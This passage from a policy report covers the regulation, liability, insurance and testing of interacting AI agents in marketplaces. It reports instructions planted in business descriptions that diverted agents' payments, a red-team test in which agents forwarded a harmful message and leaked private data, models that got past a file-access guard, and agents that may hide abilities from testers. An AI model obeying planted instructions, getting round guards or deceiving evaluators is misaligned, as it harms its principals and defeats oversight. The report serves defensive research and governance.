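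Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

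None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without these logs until it significantly changes the agent's design.

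Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can also impose daily penalties on companies it directly supervises if they fail to carry out its orders.

Even in 2028, the law would not require logging for the agents in the ice cream dispute, or for most sales agents, because their work is not a high-risk use. Where logging is required, Article 12 doesn't require the log to identify the other agents involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says that logs of inputs, outputs and errors can miss failures in how people and AI systems delegate or oversee work.

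Other parts of the Act do mention interactions. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors caused by interaction with other systems, and Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But each provider sees only its own side of an interaction, and Nugteren notes that the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also prevent a company from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. If one agent collects job applications and another ranks them, the two would count as a single high-risk system. This provision wouldn't help when agents from independent firms cause harm together but don't share a high-risk purpose.

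Under a voluntary code of practice, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models should test them for collusion and miscoordination, but only one model at a time. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones and co-authors in which two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases when combined, but in under 3 percent when used separately.

### Product liability, official guidance and competition law

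The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money that the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its agent's losses with the customer. The directive also covers damage to consumers' property, but not to property used only for business, so it wouldn't cover the supermarket's melted ice cream.

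The directive requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to it. A company therefore can't rely solely on showing that its agent worked properly on its own.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Nugteren notes that it covers the risk of one agent's mistake quickly spreading to others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists traceability and auditability among the framework's requirements, but these are voluntary, so organisations are not fined for ignoring them.

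Australia's cyber security agency and its Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) also issued voluntary guidance in 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian government's summary of the report by Reid and colleagues refers readers to this guidance for advice on making a single agent safe and reliable.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. A company can face a fine of up to $100 million, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. But rivals that independently match one another's prices don't break this law. If two AI sales agents learn to keep prices high without communicating, a prosecutor would need other evidence of an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers over unfair competition, but in 1984 an appeals court rejected its attempt to use them against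 practices that made parallel pricing easier.

Cases are easier to bring when competitors share software and data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommended rents to competing landlords using their confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Neither measure clearly covers sellers whose separate agents only watch public prices. Nugteren suggests that competition law may be better suited than the AI Act to dealing with collusion, but for these sellers a marketplace's own terms may be the only rules that apply.

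| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Treatment of interactions between agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Cover single high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 72(2) | No practical effect until the high-risk rules apply | Each provider analyses its own system's interactions |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Tests for collusion and miscoordination, one model at a time |
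| Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Courts consider foreseeable effects of connected products |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Recognises that mistakes can spread between agents |
| Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | Mainly concerns single agents |
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | In force | Covers agreements between firms, but not independent price matching |

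### Dividing the cost of joint harm

Suppose agents from three companies handle a hospital's medicine orders. They confuse milligrams with micrograms and injure a patient, whose losses come to €100,000. A court finds all three agents defective and assigns 60, 30 and 10 percent of the responsibility to their makers.

Under the directive, the patient can collect the full €100,000 from any one of the companies, which can then try to recover the others' shares under national law. If the company with the 60 percent share is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its €60,000, which the patient would lose if each company owed only its own share. This gives solvent companies a reason to check which companies' agents their own agents deal with.

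Dividing the cost can still leave too little incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose such mistakes cost €100,000 a year on average, and the company with the 10 percent share could prevent them all with a €30,000 check. The check is worthwhile overall, but it would save that company only €10,000. The three companies could agree by contract that the company able to do the check bears the whole loss, or that they all share the cost of the check.

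Courts may also struggle to determine the shares. Nugteren cites a study by Zhang and co-authors in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 percent of the time and the exact step 14.2 percent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of cases.

The directive eases the victim's burden of proof. A court can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, which could discourage it from keeping detailed logs. Where the AI Act requires logs, the six-month minimum for keeping them may also be too short, since a victim has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.

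*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. The first gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This encourages openness, but a company that has passed its audit may have less reason to prevent further harm. The second is a no-fault scheme that pays victims without deciding who was responsible. It suits harm that nobody can trace, but careful companies pay for careless ones unless each company's contribution depends on its risk.

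More legislation may follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for autonomous agents by mid-2026. The EU had withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. In October, the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

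### What insurers can price

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare lawsuit into a regular cost that a principal notices. Suppose each insured firm has a 1 percent chance a year of a $50,000 claim, for an average cost of $500. If checking units lowers the chance to 0.4 percent, the insurer can reduce the premium by up to $300. A firm would then gain from a check that costs $200, if the insurer can verify that the firm uses it.

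If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130, which would cost $6.5 million. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw would cause every claim at once, the average annual cost is still $500 per firm, but in one year out of 100 the insurer would owe $500 million. The insurer could limit how many clients use one model or cap its total payout, though a cap leaves the firms with the rest of the loss.

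Insurers also struggle to price cover for new kinds of agents because they have little claims history, and an agent's record in one setting may not predict its losses in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a system in which Claude ran a vending machine while another agent acted as its chief executive. In Anthropic's offices, the system did much better than an earlier version, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

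Some insurers may refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* identifies gaps that would remain, including losses that hit many firms at once, changes in the law and companies that can't pay. The paper still argues that insurance improves incentives for AI laboratories with little capital, which might otherwise ignore damages too large for them to pay.

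### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Insurers, certifiers and regulators all need reliable information from inside companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

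OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who act for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. The evaluators rely mainly on persuasion and publicity, and their access depends on companies' consent, which a laboratory could refuse without breaking these agreements. Evaluators inside a laboratory can study how a model behaves before its release, but they won't see most of its later dealings with other companies' agents. A marketplace could admit its own inspectors and give them access to all its transaction records. In the simulated town, such an inspector might have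 noticed that the dishonest host was upholding only its own side's complaints.

### Five areas for action

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published the memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which came out of a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. The table lists the memo's five areas for action alongside the closest existing rules.

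| Area | What the memo proposes | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and model registries | Registration with individual marketplaces; no general legal duty |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems | EU code of practice, which tests single models |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Article 72(2), for high-risk systems only |
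| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | AI Act reports of serious incidents |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | Product liability law and private contracts |

The existing incident reporting rules are poorly coordinated. Under the AI Act, model providers report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Nugteren points out that after a failure involving several agents, no authority would receive all the information. The draft guidelines on incidents also give researchers and users, who may be the first to notice a pattern across companies, no formal way to report it.

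The memo doesn't create any duties. After it was published, the Cooperative AI Foundation held a seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), about which organisations should carry out each of the five actions.

### Whether to make safeguards compulsory

Competition is the main argument for mandates. If a marketplace's logging and deposit rules reduce sellers' profit from 4 percent of sales to 3, moving to a marketplace without the rules would raise their profit by a third. Buyers might prefer the safer marketplace if they bear the harm and know which one is safer, but if outsiders bear it, neither buyers nor sellers have much reason to stay. A law that covers both marketplaces removes the advantage of having weaker rules. AI crawlers increasingly ignore robots.txt, which is consistent with this argument.

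Opponents worry that a law will lock in an early design. Until 1983, US rules allowed only sealed-beam headlights, a 1939 design, even though European carmakers already used lamps with replaceable bulbs. Agent protocols change much faster than headlights. If a law had required the session identifiers in an early version of the Model Context Protocol, its developers would have needed a change in the law to remove them in July 2026.

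Mandates can also favour large companies. A compliance programme that costs €200,000 a year takes 20 percent of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million, but only 0.02 percent at a firm with sales of €1 billion. Large firms can also shape the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents, so leaving the details to industry doesn't remove incumbents' advantage.

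The EU's experience partly supports both sides. According to the July 2026 regulation, late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, which supports having standards ready before duties apply. But because the duties were postponed, people harmed by a high-risk agent in 2027 may find that nobody was required to keep a log.

The choice may be easier for some rules than for others. A law can require firms to identify an agent's principal, preserve records and report serious incidents without choosing a message format or a type of chip, so these duties are less likely to lock in a poor design. Detailed protocols can go through trials first, as Nugteren recommends, and a law that adopts a protocol can include an expiry date. Lighter duties for firms with few agents would reduce the burden on newcomers, but the law would need to prevent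 a large operator from qualifying by splitting into many small companies.

### Where no one can exclude an agent

In an open setting, a firm may meet an agent whose principal has signed no contract, wants no certificate and lives in another country. The firm can refuse to deal with the agent but can't stop it from dealing with others. A national law may apply to the principal, but the authorities first have to find that person and then get another country's help, and the agent can do a great deal in the meantime.

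Tech Policy Press compares this with shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity, position and route. It suggests similar IDs and registries for AI systems, and treaties as a basis for cooperation between countries. Enforcement could also work as it does in shipping. No country governs the high seas, but a ship eventually needs a port, and port authorities can inspect and detain it. Agents need computing power, and many also need payment services and access to marketplaces. The companies that provide these could refuse to serve agents without a verified principal.

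Agents could find lenient providers, just as ships can switch off their transmitters and use lenient ports. An agent that runs on its owner's computer and only posts free messages may not need a payment service or a marketplace. The sites where it posts would have to exclude it themselves, and its owner could then move it to other sites. Reid and colleagues mention proof of personhood, which limits each human principal to one basic credential from which all their agents' identities derive. Sites that required it could recognise a banned principal's new agents. But someone would have to issue the credentials, and sites that didn't require them would remain open to everyone.

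## Testing the settings together before and after launch

A binding rule can still fail because another setting is weak. Suppose a marketplace fines sellers for missed deliveries. The fine depends on a log of who accepted the order, and the log depends on an identity that the seller can't easily replace. If the identity check is weak, a seller can miss a delivery, return under a new name and avoid the fine, even though the fine and the log would each pass a separate test.

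Settings that are sensible on their own can also work against each other. If a quota lets each seller send a buyer only one offer, sellers may compete to answer first instead of offering a lower price. A common protocol makes agents easier to monitor, but a flaw in it affects them all, and the marketplace may need that same protocol to tell them to stop. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system.

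Nobody can test every combination of settings. Six settings with three levels each give 729 combinations, and each combination needs many runs because agents can behave differently from run to run. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20, testers need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### From a stated failure to a monitored launch

The overseer should first write down which failure it wants to prevent, who that failure harms, how to measure it and what result would count as a pass. The enforcement rule must use a different measure, or agents can satisfy both the rule and the test without ending the harm. In the two-firm trial of fines, for example, firms could have done this by making both products while holding back output.

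*BazaarBench* (2026) offers one way to build an independent measure. It simulates a market where agents trade goods for consumers, and its platform records each item's owner and condition, what the parties agreed, and the agents' messages. A tester can compare what an agent wrote about an item with the item's actual condition, then find the sales affected. The overseer also needs to measure how much the settings hinder honest users, because blocking every sale would prevent fraud but also stop honest trade.

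The first tests should be simulations with several models, alone and mixed, that are instructed to pursue their own principals' interests. It is also worth varying the wording of those instructions. In Abdullah X's study of a confidential file, three phrasings of the same task led to the same result, a violation or none, in only 63.5 percent of cases when there were no rules. They did so in every case under the guard that checked the file's original restriction. Results also differed by model. In a further test of harder cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the weaker guard, which checked the file's current label, in 25 percent of runs, and Qwen3-235B in 16.7 percent.

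The tester then repeats the simulation with a different setting removed each time. Everything else has to stay the same. In Ng and Shen's simulated barter market, for example, all traders received the same basic prompt, and only the passage describing the rule changed. If removing a setting makes no difference, that setting may be unnecessary, or another setting may have the same effect.

The next tests add participants that try to profit by breaking the rules, and accidental faults. In their later report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend delaying replies, corrupting messages and making tools return contradictory results, to see whether each fault stays contained or spreads through the system. They also recommend slipping known errors into the human reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

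A small live trial follows, with a spending limit that the payment system enforces. If 20 agents can spend $50 each, they can spend at most $1,000 in total. That limit doesn't cap the damage from leaked data, so the trial should also ensure that the agents can't access sensitive records.

Before the full launch, the overseer should decide which results will lead it to tighten, loosen or withdraw each setting. Otherwise, it may explain away bad results or keep a burdensome rule because nobody has a reason to remove it. Except in an emergency, it should change one setting at a time so that it can tell which change caused any improvement.

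Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others, then six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. Repeating the original test can show whether the agent has changed, while an updated test can show whether it copes with the new conditions.

### What Magentic Marketplace found

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation of a whole market, built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 and 300. Each experiment ran five times.

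The main measure was the total benefit to customers, which was not part of the market's own rules. A purchase that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, if a meal costs $20 on average, a customer gains $22 by buying a suitable one for $18, but loses $15 by buying one for $15 from a restaurant without the parking they need.

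When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved almost the highest possible benefit for customers. The benefit was lower with an ordinary text search and fell further as the search returned more options. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

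Agents also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. The first offer won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market, and in many cases the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, the least extreme case. A business could therefore gain more from replying faster than from cutting its price.

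Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two problems reinforce each other. An agent that gets more search results may contact more unsuitable businesses, making it more likely that one of them makes the first offer. Someone testing the search tool alone might have counted the longer list as an improvement. The models are now more than a year old and the simulated agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so an overseer should rerun the test rather than rely on these percentages.

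Resistance to manipulation varied just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by false credentials or instructions planted in a business's description, but planted instructions often diverted all of the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version with one buyer and one seller. All 1,000 ordinary negotiations left both sides better off, but some sellers accepted a loss when buyers used strange, machine-generated arguments.

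### Trials with real users

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The platform's existing safeguards were a 30-minute delay between forum posts, limits on tool use, and restrictions on an agent's tools if its reputation score fell too low.

These safeguards left gaps. One harmful message passed among six agents, each of which disclosed private data and forwarded the message. It circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The delay on forum posts did not slow it because it travelled by direct message. In another test, a false accusation against an agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and one agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Low scores restricted access to tools, so a safeguard against bad agents could have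 penalised an honest one. A few agents also began warning the others, and some refused attacks that had worked earlier, so a single test would have missed these changes in behaviour.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a trial with real goods and money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer's owner already had.

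Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same people and goods, but only one, which used only Claude Opus 4.5, led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant balanced.

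Satisfaction surveys alone would not have revealed this disadvantage, but running parallel markets did, without requiring anyone to complete four sets of purchases. However, the participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. The trial is therefore a better guide to comparing agents than to how fines or quotas would work among rival firms.

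### When other firms' agents are closed to testing

Anthropic could run every agent in its market, but a firm that joins a marketplace can't copy its rivals' agents into a test or read their instructions. The marketplace operator can see the agents' transactions but not their models. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap, meaning that no participant can test the whole system alone.

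A firm can build substitutes for the missing agents, for instance by giving copies of its own agent different goals. But the copies may all behave alike, and the results depend on guesses about how rivals have set up their agents. If ten rivals could each use any of three versions of an agent, there are 59,049 possible combinations.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace's rules require joint testing and that its operator provide a shared test environment. Firms could connect their agents remotely, so that the operator can observe what each agent does without receiving its model or prompt. The operator would then share the results, though it may need to withhold individual prices from rival sellers.

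A firm might still submit a well-behaved agent and launch a different one. The operator could ask for proof that the launched version matches the tested one, and compare the agent's early transactions with its test results. Even an agent that passes both checks might behave differently later. Reid and colleagues point out that one example can prove an agent has an ability, but no test can prove it lacks one it has reason to hide. Spending limits and monitoring should therefore stay in place after an agent passes. In the open setting, where nobody can require joint tests, a firm has to test its agent against hostile stand-ins for other agents.

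### A marketplace of 200 agents

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A marketplace has 160 agents that book deliveries for small firms and 40 that sell courier services. Each buyer's agent makes one booking an hour over a ten-hour day, for a total of 1,600 bookings.

The marketplace's rules are meant to prevent buyers from overpaying or paying for deliveries that never arrive. The simulation sets the couriers' costs, so the tester knows a competitive price is $20. The settings pass if the average price is no more than $21 and no more than 2 percent of paid deliveries go missing. None of the enforcement rules uses price, and the tester counts missing parcels from the simulation's records, not from the complaints that cost couriers their deposits.

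| Setting | First version |
|---|---|
| Interaction charge | 1 cent per message, paid by the sender |
| Deposit | $500 per courier, with a loss of $100 for each proven missed delivery |
| Request quota | Five couriers per booking |
| Log fields | Agent, principal, authority, exact message, time and preceding step |
| Default protocol | A standard booking form; each offer goes to the buyer's agent as soon as it arrives |
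| Halt threshold | New bookings stop after 20 in one minute |

In the first test, only 1 percent of deliveries go missing, but the average price is $24, so the settings fail. The tester suspects collusion and checks the logs. The recorded times show that buyers' agents accepted the first offer in 1,280 bookings, at an average of $25, and paid an average of $20 in the other 320. Slower couriers kept offering about $20 throughout, which makes collusion unlikely. The fastest couriers charged more because speed alone won them the work. Fines for collusion would have punished the wrong behaviour, and a larger quota wouldn't have helped agents that stop at the first offer.

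The tester changes the default protocol so that the marketplace holds offers and releases them together every ten minutes, cheapest first. The average price falls to $20.50, but each release sets off about 27 bookings within a minute and triggers the halt. A threshold of 40 would stop these false alarms but would also let a real surge grow twice as large. Instead, the tester has the marketplace hold each booking's offers for two minutes after the request. Bookings spread out again, the halts stop and the average price stays at $20.50.

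This change adds two minutes to every booking, even for honest users, and 32 urgent customers a day go elsewhere. The other 1,568 bookings cost $3.50 less each, which saves buyers about $5,500 a day. Couriers that invested in fast replies lose their advantage, even if they never overcharged. Under the settings that didn't change, a typical booking involves 11 messages, which add 11 cents, and the deposits tie up $20,000.

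The tester then makes ten of the 40 couriers dishonest and removes settings from the revised design.

| What the tester removes | Average price | Paid deliveries that go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20.50 | 1.5% |
| Two-minute hold on offers | $24.00 | 1.5% |
| Deposit | $20.50 | 9% |
| Log fields | $20.50 | 9% |
| Interaction charge | $20.50 | 1.5% |
| Request quota | $20.60 | 1.5% |
| Interaction charge and request quota | $22.80 | 1.5% |
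| Halt threshold | $20.50 | 1.5% |

Removing the log does as much harm as removing the deposit, because the marketplace can no longer prove who missed a delivery. Removing only the charge or only the quota changes little, because either one is enough to stop agents from asking all 40 couriers. With both removed, agents choose badly from long lists of offers. Removing one setting at a time would have missed this, so the tester should also remove pairs that might do the same job, which is manageable because six settings have only 15 pairs.

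The halt has no effect on an ordinary day, so it needs its own test. The tester has a courier mistakenly offer a $20 delivery for $2. Without the halt, 150 agents book it within a minute and the courier loses $2,700. With the halt, the courier accepts 20 bookings and loses $360.

The live trial has 16 buyers and four couriers. Each buyer can spend $200, enough for nine bookings at $20.50, so the trial puts at most $3,200 at risk and produces about 144 bookings. That is enough bookings to detect a large rise in prices, but too few to tell reliably whether 1 percent or 3 percent of deliveries go missing. The marketplace therefore raises the spending limit in stages.

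After launch, the marketplace can't see the couriers' real costs, so its staff collect quotes for the same routes from couriers outside the marketplace. It also asks a random sample of recipients whether their parcels arrived. It adopts these rules in advance:

- **Tighten.** If prices are more than 5 percent above outside quotes for two weeks, it holds offers for three minutes. If more than 2 percent of deliveries go missing, it raises the deposit.
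- **Loosen.** If both measures pass for eight weeks, it tries a one-minute hold in one city. It keeps the shorter hold there if prices don't rise.
- **Withdraw.** After three months, it drops the interaction charge in one city and keeps the quota. If nothing gets worse, it drops the charge everywhere.

Using whole cities keeps the comparison cleaner than choosing agents at random, because agents under different rules would otherwise trade with each other.

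### Warning signs after launch

The same warning sign can have several causes, so the overseer should first limit the damage or gather better evidence, without assuming a particular cause.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds fewer violations but buyers still overpay | Sellers have adapted to what the detector checks | Compare prices with outside quotes and audit random sales |
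| One seller wins far more orders than its prices or quality explain | Agents take the first offer, or the search tool favours that seller | Release offers together and shuffle the search results |
| Fines fall while complaints rise | Logs are incomplete, or sellers return under new names | Compare both sides' records and recheck who owns each agent |
| Many agents request exactly the maximum | The limit has become a target, or it is too low | Compare requests with actual use and explain what the limit is for |
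| Halts occur at regular times | A rule releases activity all at once | Spread the releases out before raising the threshold |
| Many agents make the same error on the same day | They share a flawed model, program or protocol | Turn off the affected feature and switch to the tested fallback |
| An agent's reputation collapses within hours | Serious misconduct, or a coordinated attack | Stop new votes from affecting access and check who controls the voters |
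| Behaviour changes after a model upgrade | The new version responds differently to fees or instructions | Lower the agent's spending limit and repeat the original tests |
| Honest users leave or trade elsewhere | Charges, deposits or delays cost them too much | Ask those who left, then loosen the costliest setting in a small trial |
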